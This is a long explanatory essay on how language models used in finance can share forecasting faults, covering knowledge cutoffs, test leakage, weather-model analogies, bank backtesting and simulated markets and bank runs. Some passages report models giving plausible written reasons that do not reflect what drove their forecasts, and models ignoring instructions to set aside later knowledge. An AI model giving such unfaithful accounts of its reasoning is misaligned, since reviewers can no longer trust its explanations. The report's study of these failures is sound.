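Suppose a central bank has long cut interest rates at 20% of the meetings it held while unemployment was rising. Two months after a model's cutoff, a new law requires the bank to put jobs ahead of inflation, and it starts cutting rates at half of such meetings. Economists call a lasting change like this a structural break.

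Without search or a correction in the prompt, the model will answer as if the old law, governor and interest rate were still in place, and its forecast will be close to 20%. Every user then gets a forecast about 30 percentage points too low. Averaging twenty answers doesn't help, and neither does using another company's model with a similar cutoff.

Search can supply the new law, the new governor and the latest unemployment figures if the system looks for them. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. Its answer cited older, looser American standards and left out the European Union's adoption of that level as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's likely cutoff. The question gives no sign that the rules have changed, so a system that searches only when a question seems to concern recent events could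 give the same answer.

A model may still rely on an old base rate after its search finds relevant new evidence. Suppose its prior knowledge has the weight of 40 meetings, eight of which brought a cut, and the articles it finds describe eight meetings under the new law, four of which brought a cut. Pooling them all gives 12/48, or 25%. A forecaster who realised that the law had made the old record irrelevant would use only the recent meetings and say about 50%. Language models don't literally add up meetings, but decades of commentary could outweigh a few new articles in a similar way.

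A model may also interpret new documents using outdated assumptions. For example, a central bank might once have left rates alone for months after calling itself "patient", but now use the word when it is waiting for one more bad jobs figure. A model that relies on the old meaning will misread the bank's latest statement. Recent articles may explain the new meaning, so this error is probably most common in the first weeks after the change, before anyone has written much about it.

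A traditional weather model avoids this problem because the laws of physics stay the same and each run starts from the current state of the atmosphere. A bank's risk model has the problem, but its 250-day window drops the old data within a year, even if nobody at the bank has noticed the change. A language model has no similar way to drop old data, and even its successor will be trained on far more text about the old law than about the new one.

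There is little evidence on how much of this error remains after a search. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes an earlier test of eight models on medical questions whose answers had changed as research advanced. The models often gave the outdated answer, apparently because older literature dominated their training text. Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia gave models the same economic figures under different dates, some real and some well after the models' release. They told the models to use no knowledge from after a set date, so the forecasts should have stayed the same, but every model failed this test. Some of the difference may come from leakage, so the test can't isolate the effect of missing background knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev expect search to restore only part of that knowledge.

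*FOReCAst* (2025), however, found no steady decline in accuracy as questions moved further from a model's cutoff, which suggests that forecasting depends less on recent knowledge than answering factual questions does. But a structural break that affected only a few of the many questions would barely change average accuracy, and those few could be the ones that matter most to banks.

### Different cutoffs and old versions

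If two companies' models have different cutoffs, a break that falls between the two dates will mislead mainly the users of the older model. In practice the dates are close together. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives the stated cutoff as late 2024 for GPT-5.5 and early 2025 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper tested the three models on forecasting questions that closed from September 2026 onwards. By then, 22 to 24 months had passed since GPT-5.5's cutoff and about 20 months since the other two. If a break was equally likely in any month, at least five out of six breaks since GPT-5.5's cutoff also came after the other two cutoffs.

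A wider spread of cutoffs would leave fewer institutions exposed to any one break, but some would have to use older models with less knowledge of everything else. Buyers also can't always tell how widely their models' cutoffs are spread, because some developers don't publish them. DeepSeek states no cutoff for V3.2, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), and *LibEvoBench* left out Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models because Alibaba doesn't publish their cutoffs. *FinCutBench* had to estimate the cutoff of one Qwen3.5 model from its answers, and arrived at December 2025.

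The risk grows if many institutions stay on one version of a model. A bank that has tested a version may keep it to avoid retesting, even as its training data falls further out of date each month. If the bank's competitors keep the same version, they all depend on search to fill the same gaps. Institutions that upgrade at different times will have different cutoffs even if they buy from one company. But a supplier can end this variety by withdrawing an old version, because its remaining users must then switch at about the same time. Researchers also face this problem. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models use documents, left Claude 3.7 out of some experiments because it was unavailable.

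### Weather models that learned from the same past

Most machine-learned weather models learned from the same historical record, ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. Their training data typically start in 1979 and end between 2015 and 2017. Each forecast begins with current observations, much as a language model with search begins with current news.

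Starting a weather model from current observations doesn't remove every trace of its training period. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) examined forecasts by Nvidia's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, whose training data centre on 1997 and 1998. Two to nine days into the forecasts, temperatures were still biased towards the climate of those years.

Learned models may also have trouble with weather more extreme than any in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and a Chinese model called Fuxi on records set in 2018 and 2020. The learned models mostly beat the European Centre's physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model did better on records of heat, cold and wind at almost every lead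 time. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and these errors grew with the margin over the old record. The learned models also tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data.

Earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that learned models predict the paths of tropical cyclones well but underestimate the strength of the most extreme storms. Yet GraphCast did well at predicting Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall, possibly because it had learned from similar weather in other regions.

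Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison on record-breaking weather was unfair. The learned models it used were built to minimise squared error, so each predicts an average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 41°C and a 70% chance of 36°C, the average is 37.5°C. If the existing record were 39°C, that forecast would miss the 30% chance of breaking it, even if the model's probabilities were exactly right.

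Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, and found that two newer Google models, GenCast and FGN, beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for FGN. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often. GenCast and FGN had also learned from ERA5, so models trained on the same data don't have to miss the same extremes, and whether they do also depends on what they are trained to minimise.

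Tropical cyclones provide clearer evidence of an inherited error. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds by similar amounts. ERA5 also underestimates these winds, and further training on the European Centre's operational data had not removed the error from the models.

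It is less clear whether learned weather models' errors are more alike than those of physics-based models. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten learned models with different architectures from the same 30 starting dates. By their figures, averaging all ten forecasts would remove about half of the squared error one day ahead and about 40% five days ahead. If the models' errors were independent, it would remove 90%. Garg and colleagues conclude that data and training methods matter more than architecture, which also makes architecture a less likely explanation for why language models are similar. But some of the shared error arises because the weather is unpredictable, which would also affect physics-based models, and the study didn't include any.

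Craig, Selz and colleagues, in *The physics of AI weather models*, found that the size of errors five days ahead rose and fell together more closely among learned models than between learned and physics-based models. The researchers call their conclusions tentative, and models can make large errors on the same days but in different places. Physics-based models also share faults. Brands, in *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, found similar errors among climate models that use similar atmospheric components.

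A trait that learned weather models share can also be useful. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that small errors grow too slowly in these models because their training data leave out fine detail. With more detail, the models behaved more like the real atmosphere, but their forecasts became less accurate.

Forecasters can reduce shared errors by combining learned and physics-based models. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) combined a learned ensemble from the European Centre with a physics-based one from Britain's Met Office. This improved forecasts of temperature and wind, especially where the two ensembles had different kinds of error.

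Because ERA5 is public, researchers can also check the record itself for mistakes. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports one that a learned model helped to find. Outside researchers can't check the training text of the leading language models in the same way.

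## Why are shared faults in language models harder to find in advance?

Outsiders without access to a language model's training text have to look for its faults in its forecasts. Weather centres and banks also test their models by comparing forecasts with what happened, and these tests work much better in ordinary conditions than in rare crises. Language models are hard to test even in ordinary conditions, mainly because their training text may include the outcomes of past events.

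### Rerunning past weather

The European Centre continually monitors its forecasts and publishes their scores, as described in its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. But the Centre warns in *Creation of M-Climate*, a page of its user guide, that the live record of any one system is far too small to establish how good the system is. It therefore also runs hindcasts, in which the current model forecasts the weather from dates in the past. Each set covers nine starting dates around the same time of year in each of the last 20 years, with 11 runs from each date. That makes 20 × 9 × 11 = 1,980 forecasts of, say, the temperature in one town three days ahead.

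Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues explain in *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re-forecasts proves beneficial* that hindcasts show the model's own climate, the weather it tends to produce for a given place and season. Suppose the hindcasts for a town in early February average 4°C, but the real average was 3°C. A new forecast of 6°C is two degrees above the model's average, so a forecaster can read it as 5°C.

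The 1,980 forecasts provide fewer separate tests than their number suggests, because the 11 runs from each date are compared with the same weather, and there are only 20 winters. An event that happens once a century has an 18% chance of happening in any 20 years, so hindcasts often contain no example of it.

Weather scientists can also look for the part of the model that causes an error. Haiden, Sandu and colleagues, in *Addressing biases in near-surface forecasts*, investigated why winter nights in much of Europe were 0.5 to 1°C warmer than forecast. When they looked only at clear nights in central Europe, the error almost vanished, which suggested a problem with clouds. Weather stations and satellites confirmed that the model produced too little cloud. But nights with the right amount of cloud contributed about half of the error, so missing cloud was only part of the cause. In parts of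 Scandinavia the forecasts were several degrees too warm, partly because the model treated snow as a single layer, which cools slowly. When the model used several layers, its temperatures fell 2 to 3°C further on calm nights.

Finding the cause doesn't always improve the forecast. Removing the model's unrealistic limit on how far the air near the ground can cool made forecasts worse, because the limit had been hiding part of the cloud error. The European Centre (2026) also warns that some faults in its physics-based model are very rare, last a single calculation step and are very hard to spot.

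An opaque model can be easy to test if outcomes are plentiful. The Centre's machine-learned model has no separate part for snow or cloud, yet its errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables. *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* traces one of the model's faults, overly smooth forecasts, to training that minimised squared error. A fair hindcast for a learned model must use years outside its training data, but each of those years provides daily measurements from all over the world.

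### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks test value-at-risk models by counting exceptions, which are days when the loss was larger than the model's figure. The standard rule comes from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basle Committee (now spelled Basel), which sets international standards for bank regulation. A model that covers 99% of days should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The rule sorts the number of exceptions into three zones. The table shows how often models of different quality would land in each zone, assuming one day's result doesn't affect the next.

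| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Model covers 99% of days | Covers 98% | Covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

In the yellow zone, a bank must usually hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances. A model that covers 98% of days has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone, even though its value at risk is about 12% too low if losses follow a normal curve.

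The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current version of the rule, has the same thresholds but calls the middle zone amber. It also requires a second test, which compares the daily profits implied by the risk model with those from the bank's full valuation of the same positions. A poor match suggests that the risk model leaves something out. Because this test uses every day's result, it can reveal a fault without a large loss.

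Exception counts gave little warning of the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their value at risk was about twice as high as their trading results required. During the crisis, all five had too many exceptions, often in clusters. Over the whole period, however, four of the five had exceptions on close to the expected 1% of days. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that the banks' value at risk was again too high after the crisis.

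Supervisors also apply the rule to each bank separately, and it is most lenient about failures that banks share. The Basle Committee recommends more capital for a fault that a bank can correct, and contrasts this with a burst of volatility that "nearly all models may fail to predict". It also allows supervisors to respond differently to ten exceptions if a sudden change in markets caused them all. This may be fair to each bank, but it makes the number of exceptions a poor warning of correlated failure.

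Anyone who knew that most of the five banks relied on several years of past price movements could have predicted the fault. If volatility jumps from 16% to 40%, losses will exceed the old value at risk on about 18% of days instead of 1%, until the estimate catches up. These days are called exceptions. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' figures moved together much more closely in the crisis than before, mainly because all of them were slowly catching up with the rise in volatility. A formula that gave more weight to recent days produced no clusters of exceptions. In a 2002 study, five years before the crisis began, Berkowitz and O'Brien had reported clusters after Russia's 1998 default.

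### Models that may know the answer

A bank can give its formula data up to 2006 and see how it would have performed in 2008, because the formula contains no information about the crisis. But a language model trained on text about the crisis still has that information when it answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this and several less obvious kinds of leakage.

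Testers can choose events from after a model's stated knowledge cutoff, but the model may still have information about them. When asked about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in November 2023, GPT-4o replied that it had no record of one, which was consistent with its stated cutoff of October. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place. This doesn't prove that the model had information from after October, because the press had already discussed a possible visit that month. Suppliers can also add recent facts to the instructions that accompany every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's chatbot reportedly mentioned the January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

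Search can also leak later information into a test. Testers can limit a search to pages from before a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize that was announced that October. Even when a search returns only old pages, their ranking can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic. A search engine that only matches words would avoid this ranking problem, but it would find worse articles.

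Sometimes a model can infer the answer from the question. Suppose a tester in 2025 gave a model a question written in 2021, asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The tester must already have known the outcome, and the queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer had to be no. Paleka and colleagues estimate that a model could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 test by Halawi and others this way, and at least 10% of those in a 2025 test by Tao and others.

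Questions written from later news reports have further problems, because news mostly covers things that happened. In one such set, by Dai and others, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Companies that close also drop out of the news, so someone writing questions from 2025 articles would be unlikely to ask about the later revenue of a firm that closed early that year, although a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about it. Such a test leaves out some of the cases where an optimistic forecast would have been most wrong.

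Tests of financial models can also leak information from after the forecast date. Enron, the American energy company, restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. Researchers can fix this by finding the old accounts, but they can't easily remove what a language model has learned.

Leakage is especially likely to hide a shared fault. The crises that would make the best tests are also the most written about, so models from every company may do well on the 2008 crisis because their training data all included what happened. Their joint success would then be weak evidence of how well they would forecast the next crisis.

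### The same figures in 2008 and 2030

Some researchers try to prevent leakage by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev found that every model failed their "fake date" tests, which suggests that this instruction is unreliable. They tested three models from Chinese companies, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 dates from 2005 to 2025. For each date, they gave the model the American interest rate, economic growth and inflation at that time, and asked for the value of one of them a year later. They also told the model to use no other knowledge from the three years before that date or from any time after it.

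A second prompt gave the same figures but changed the current date to 15 February 2030, so a model that followed the instruction should have answered both prompts the same way. The researchers collected 100 answers to each prompt, for a total of 144,000 across the three models and three quantities.

Forecasts for every quantity differed depending on whether the prompt gave the real date or 2030, most of all around the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. All the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when the prompt gave that date than when it gave 2030. They were supposed to use no information from after November 2005 except the three figures, but most of their answers treated those figures as the start of a recession. For May 2021, the growth forecasts were higher with the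 real date than with 2030, because the models used information about the recovery from the pandemic.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran another version of the test in which the models could use information from up to the date of the forecast. The models failed this version as well, but here the difference does not have to come from leakage, since any forecaster in November 2008 knew that the banks were in trouble. Either way, a model trained on detailed accounts of 2008 will not have such accounts to draw on for a crisis that comes after its training.

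The stated date itself had some effect. When the researchers compared different future dates, Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. Most of these differences were smaller than those between real and fake dates, so they don't explain the overall result. The tests also can't measure how much leakage improves a model's score. Some newer models that reason at length before answering might follow the instruction better than the three tested, which answered without long reasoning.

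### How many new questions are enough?

Questions about the future avoid leakage, but the answers take time to arrive. Suppose that all the leading models overestimate the chance of change by five percentage points. On any one question, luck hides a bias of this size. With a squared error of 0.16, about the Brier score of the best model on Spiro's Metaculus questions, the typical error on one question is 0.4, or 40 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias b at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about

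n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.16 / b² ≈ 1.25/b²

independent questions. That is about 500 questions for a bias of five points and 1,400 for three. Testing twenty models on the same questions instead of one would reduce the number only a little, because luck affects all the models' errors in the same way.

Chance also affects a model's results on questions about one event in much the same way, so those questions count as fewer independent ones. The formula for the effective number of forecasters, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], also gives the effective number of questions if r is the correlation between a model's errors on different questions. If 500 questions all concern one banking crisis and r is 0.3, they count as 500/150.7, or about three independent questions. Adding more questions about that crisis can't raise the effective number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the 500 questions instead cover 50 unrelated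 events, with about ten questions each and the same r within each event, they count as about 135 independent questions.

Paleka and colleagues describe how related questions can make a guess look like skill. A forecaster in 2023 could pick a winner of the 2024 American presidential election and base every forecast about politics in 2025 on that choice. If each candidate had an even chance, the forecaster would be equally likely to do extremely well or fail completely. If models from several companies made the same guess and were lucky, they might all score well on a test because of a habit that would later make them fail together.

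Economic forecasts are particularly slow to test. The American central bank has eight scheduled meetings a year to set interest rates, so collecting 500 test cases would take over 60 years, even if each decision were independent of the last. Eliseev and Seleznev note that too little economic data has appeared since the models were released to judge their forecasts with confidence. Tests on sports or weekly share prices give results much sooner, but a model's bias about football may differ from its bias about recessions.

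### Can anyone trace the error?

When a bank's losses exceed value at risk too often, its staff can check a list of possible causes. The Basle Committee's examples include an overseas office reporting its positions wrongly and a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. Whatever a language model has learned about how a central bank responds to unemployment is spread over a huge set of numbers that also produce its answers on every other subject, so there is no separate equation or component to check.

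*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Wild, 2026) argues that models trained on language cannot provide reproducible results, calibrated uncertainty, or a way to trace each output to the records behind it. The claim about reproducibility goes too far, since Thinking Machines obtained 1,000 identical texts by controlling the order of the calculations. The inability to trace outputs is a more serious problem, because when a forecast is wrong, nobody can look up which training documents caused the error.

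Established methods for checking weather and engineering models are hard to apply to very large neural networks, according to Highfield (2026) in *How Science Works*. Highfield describes a new method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling that estimates how uncertainty in a network's internal numbers affects some of its predictions. The method has not yet been shown to catch false statements by a chatbot.

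The reasons a model writes for its forecast may not show what produced the forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev read a random sample of these explanations. Given figures from November 2008, DeepSeek often rated the danger to growth above the danger of inflation, and gave the already low interest rate as the reason. This explanation sounds sensible and doesn't mention the financial crisis. But when the same figures were dated 2030, DeepSeek rated inflation the greater danger. The low interest rate was in both prompts, so it can't explain why the forecasts differed.

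Kimi's explanations often mentioned financial stress from after the permitted date. Qwen3, when allowed knowledge up to August 2008, described the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. A reviewer who relied on written reasons would have caught these cases but might well have approved DeepSeek's. If reviewers at many banks receive equally plausible reasons, they may all approve the same error. Eliseev and Seleznev say that researchers still have no systematic way to detect when a model's explanation doesn't match the real basis for its answer, although tools for examining the inside of models are improving.

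### When the supplier changes the model

A track record applies to one version of a model. Weather centres change their models, but they can run the new version on past years to produce forecasts called hindcasts. Before the European Centre switched its hindcasts to a new dataset of past weather in 2019, Vitart and colleagues ran a test series alongside the existing one for a summer and compared the results. A new language model can't build up a track record this way, because it may have learned the outcomes of old questions in training.

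Users who want the most capable model must therefore often start again in checking forecasts against results. Eliseev and Seleznev observed that the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, rarely included a model more than two months old. Within two months, a bank would probably see few results from forecasts that look a year ahead.

Paleka and colleagues say that most suppliers don't change a version's weights after release. A bank can therefore keep testing the same version until the supplier retires it. But if the supplier changes the model behind a product name without notice, as Graham and colleagues warned, none of its users has a record that would help them recognise a new fault. In the 1990s, by contrast, each bank could decide when to change its own risk model. Central control does, however, let a supplier that discovers a fault correct it for everyone at once.

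### What repeated questioning can find

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers, so a tester can change one assumption and measure its effect more easily than with a person. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of seven percentage points, about what the *AIA Forecaster* results implied, 100 answers to each of two prompts are enough to detect a difference of three points. Detecting a three-point bias from outcomes takes about 1,400 settled questions. However, comparing repeated answers shows how the model responds to a change, but not whether its forecast is right.

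Some responses must be wrong whatever happens. If a model gives a 30% chance of a rate cut by March and a 25% chance of one by June, the forecasts contradict each other, because any cut by March is also a cut by June. Other responses are suspicious but could be right. For example, a bank could ask about loan losses with unemployment at 4% and again at 8%, and it should worry if the forecast hardly changes. It could also ask how likely each of 1,000 small firms is to default. If the average is 1% but 3% of such firms default in a normal year, either the coming year is unusually good or the model is too optimistic.

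A bank can run all these tests before any outcome is known. If models from several companies respond in the same odd way, the bank has found a possible shared fault without having to work out how much of a forecast's success or failure was luck.

In the fake date tests, for example, the 2030 prompts with figures from November 2008 show roughly how the models would respond to the start of a crisis absent from their training data. All three forecast higher growth, inflation and interest rates than they did when told it was 2008. By the autumn of 2009, American output and consumer prices were lower than a year earlier. The models therefore seem to share a tendency to miss such a crisis, although an economist who saw only those three figures might have missed it too. A better test would include the news and market prices of the time with the names and dates disguised, but more detail would make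 it easier for a model to recognise 2008.

Institutions can also log every prompt, retrieved document, model version and answer. After a bad forecast, they can rerun the prompt without one of the documents and see whether the answer changes. This test would quickly have explained why a model asked about the MATS academic programme answered about a trucking show. The test works only while the supplier still offers the same model version. It is also better at finding a document that misled the model than at finding something false it learned in training.

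One bank's log can't show whether other banks made the same mistake, but a supervisor could compare logs from many banks. Supervisors already have some experience with this kind of data. O'Brien and Szerszen could compare five banks because the banks gave the Federal Reserve their daily value at risk and trading results. Supervisors could also have every bank ask its system the same questions on the same day. The answers would immediately show how similar the forecasts were, but not whether they were wrong.

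Live benchmarks help reveal shared faults because they record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as the World Cup experiment did. When the archive is public, anyone can check whether models from different companies erred in the same direction, and a supplier can't quietly drop its worst forecasts. A general bias of five percentage points should become visible after several hundred unrelated questions. But Paleka and colleagues point out that many benchmarks take their questions from websites where people choose subjects they enjoy forecasting. Their forecasts are also online, so a model with search may score well by copying them.

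These methods could reveal some shared faults before a crisis, such as a tendency to overestimate change or a failure to respond to rising unemployment. They are much less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in conditions nobody has thought to describe. Counting exceptions in 2006 would not have revealed such a fault in value at risk either, but the formula showed how slowly the banks' figures would respond to a jump in volatility. To find out how a language model would respond, someone has to think of the jump and ask about it.

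## When does agreement among forecasters do harm?

Feedback occurs when acting on a forecast changes the outcome. If most lenders expect a company to fail, for example, they may withdraw their credit and so make it fail. Weather forecasts don't have this effect on a storm's course. Language models can forecast both kinds of event, so the amount of feedback depends on what institutions ask them and what they do with the answers.

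A simple formula shows why feedback makes shared errors worse. Let q be the chance of an event if institutions act on an accurate forecast, and let p be the average forecast they actually act on. If k is the strength of the feedback, the chance of the event becomes

q + k(p − q).

Take q as 10% and p as 30%, so that the average forecast is 20 percentage points too high.

| Feedback | k | Chance of the event | Error that testers would measure |
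|---|---|---|---|
| People act to prevent the event | −0.5 | 0% | 30 points |
| None | 0 | 10% | 20 points |
| Partly self-fulfilling | 0.5 | 20% | 10 points |
| Fully self-fulfilling | 1 | 30% | 0 points |

The formula uses only the average forecast, so scattered errors mostly cancel out and the chance of the event stays close to 10%. An error that the forecasters share shifts the average and therefore changes that chance.

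Positive feedback also hides the error. In the last row, the forecast looks perfectly calibrated, although acting on it has tripled the chance of the event. When k is 0.5, testers see only half the true bias, so they need four times as many settled questions to detect it.

### A flood, an election and a bank run

Shared error can do great harm even when there is no feedback from the forecasts to the event they predict. Suppose ten towns on one river use forecasts to decide whether to hire pumps. Each town fails to prepare for 30% of floods, and each prepared town has enough spare pumps to protect one other. If the towns' errors are independent, about three are unprepared for a typical flood, and the other seven can help them. On average, only 0.12 towns per flood go without pumps. If all ten rely on the same forecast, the average number of unprepared towns is still three, but the towns are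 either all prepared or all unprepared. In 30% of floods, all ten go without pumps because none has any to lend. The average across all floods is therefore three towns without pumps, 25 times as many as when errors are independent.

An election involves a little more feedback. Voters never see a bank's private forecast, so it can't affect the result. A published forecast might, because supporters of a party that looks certain to win may not bother to vote, and donors may give up on a party that looks certain to lose, though these effects could partly cancel out. Banks that trade on the forecast will also move the currency and share prices before the vote. If the other party wins, they may all try to reverse those trades the next morning and lose a lot of money, even if the forecast had almost no effect on the result.

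In a bank run, the forecast can bring about the failure. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when depositors asked for more than $40 billion in a single day. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years, so it can meet sudden withdrawals only by selling assets, often at a loss. If many company treasurers get a 30% forecast of failure from the same model and withdraw, the bank may well fail, and the forecast will then look too low. Each treasurer will have been right to withdraw, given what the others did. Their agreement causes the harm, but a later check might not show that anyone was wrong.

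### Traders who read the same news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models trade alike. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, as well as recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then subtracted the part of its trading that the price gap explained. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010, which implies a correlation between models of about 0.010/0.021, or 0.48.

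More capable models had more similar remainders. Across the 21 pairs, capability and a shared supplier together explained 48% of the variation in correlation when the researchers measured capability by a public ranking, and 58% when they used a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a supplier made no detectable difference on its own. Kim and colleagues likewise found that accuracy mattered more than the supplier for wrong answers on the Helm leaderboard.

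These correlations are between trades, though, not forecast errors. The remaining correlation includes sensible reactions to volatility or analysts' opinions, which two good traders would share. Weaker models may also vary more between runs, and averaging five answers would not remove all that noise, so their correlations would look lower even if they had the same tendencies. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, most of them small and cheap, so the link with capability is less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

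Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for one share. The share's true value began at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Purchases raised the price and sales lowered it. Some traders bought and sold at random, while the others were copies of one language model, each with a roughly accurate estimate of the true value. The more model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the value. When every trader except the market maker was a model, the average gap between price and value (the tracking error) was 1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest error because it traded most heavily in response to gaps.

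The researchers next added eight false comments to every round, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high. The tracking error now rose with the number of model traders. In a market with only model traders, it was five to seven times as high as in a market with only random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were mixed and harmless, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

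The researchers ran each version of the first market five times and each version of the second only three times, so the figures are rough. The false comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly tests whether they follow instructions, and real commentary is seldom unanimous for so long. But the reversal is large, and it happens because agreement moves the price quickly towards whatever the traders think the share is worth. This helps if they are right and does damage if they have all read the same false report.

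In the simulation, a wrong share price could not harm the company, because the share's true value followed a fixed schedule. A real company whose share price collapses may have trouble borrowing, and this may reduce its value enough to justify the low price.

### Shared opinions and automatic selling

Kohli, an independent researcher, based the simulation of agents managing clients' savings on the actual share returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow rules and are not language models. Each agent's opinion of a share combines a part common to all suppliers' models, a part from its own supplier and a part that reflects its client. Kohli took the size of the common part from the floor that Ross and colleagues measured, so the two studies are not independent evidence of how alike models are.

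Half of the agents also cut their holdings automatically when volatility rose, and three in ten halved their exposure to shares after a client lost 15%. Kohli measured how far the agents themselves pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When they managed 5% of the market, they pushed it down by about 1.4%. The table shows how much several changes altered this effect, with 95% confidence intervals.

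| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers instead of one dominant supplier | +0.2% (±5) |
| Large independent noise added to each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different settings for each agent's automatic rules | −52% (±6) |
| Varied settings, trades spread over five days and a cap on daily trading | −63% (±4) |

The number of suppliers made almost no difference because the agents' opinions compared one share with another. An agent buys the share it prefers and sells the other, so shared opinions mostly move money between companies, whereas the automatic rules sell everything at once, as portfolio insurance did in 1987. Adding noise to the opinions did not help, and it made agents trade so much that their clients lost the equivalent of 2.3% a year.

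Shared opinions about the whole market can do more harm than shared opinions about individual shares. Kohli also made the agents too pessimistic about returns for five days, as if their models had misread the news. When this affected every supplier's model, the agents pushed the market down 1.2%, nearly as much as in the worst periods of the main simulation. When it affected only one supplier, the fall was 1.05% if that supplier served 80% of clients and 0.19% if it served 10%. Having more suppliers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one company's model, but not from a fault that all the models share. A forecast that a recession is likely is more like this pessimism than like a preference for one share over another, so the +0.2% in the table shouldn't reassure institutions that ask models about recessions.

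The speed of a crash also matters. Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the rapid crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined measures in place. They did not deepen the slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and bought again before the market reached its lowest point.

These results depend on Kohli's assumptions about how the agents trade, although the combined measures still cut the worst falls by 59 to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions. The measures keep agents from acting on the same day, whether or not their forecasts are alike. This reduces the harm without changing any agent's opinions.

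### When it pays to leave first

Fu and colleagues used language models to simulate a bank run. Fifteen copies of one model played depositors who decided in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank could repay everyone if enough of them left their money in, but early withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a discount. The depositors could not talk to one another and saw only the bank's overall position in the previous round. The bank failed in 77% of runs, across seven models with five runs each.

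The result depended heavily on the model. The bank survived all five runs with DeepSeek's model and none with two GPT models, a Claude Sonnet model or a GLM model. In a second game, eight lenders whose loans came due at different times could renew them or demand their money. The borrower defaulted in all five runs with DeepSeek's model but in only two of five with the Claude model. DeepSeek's model was therefore not cautious or trusting in general, and a regulator could not have identified the safe supplier from either game alone.

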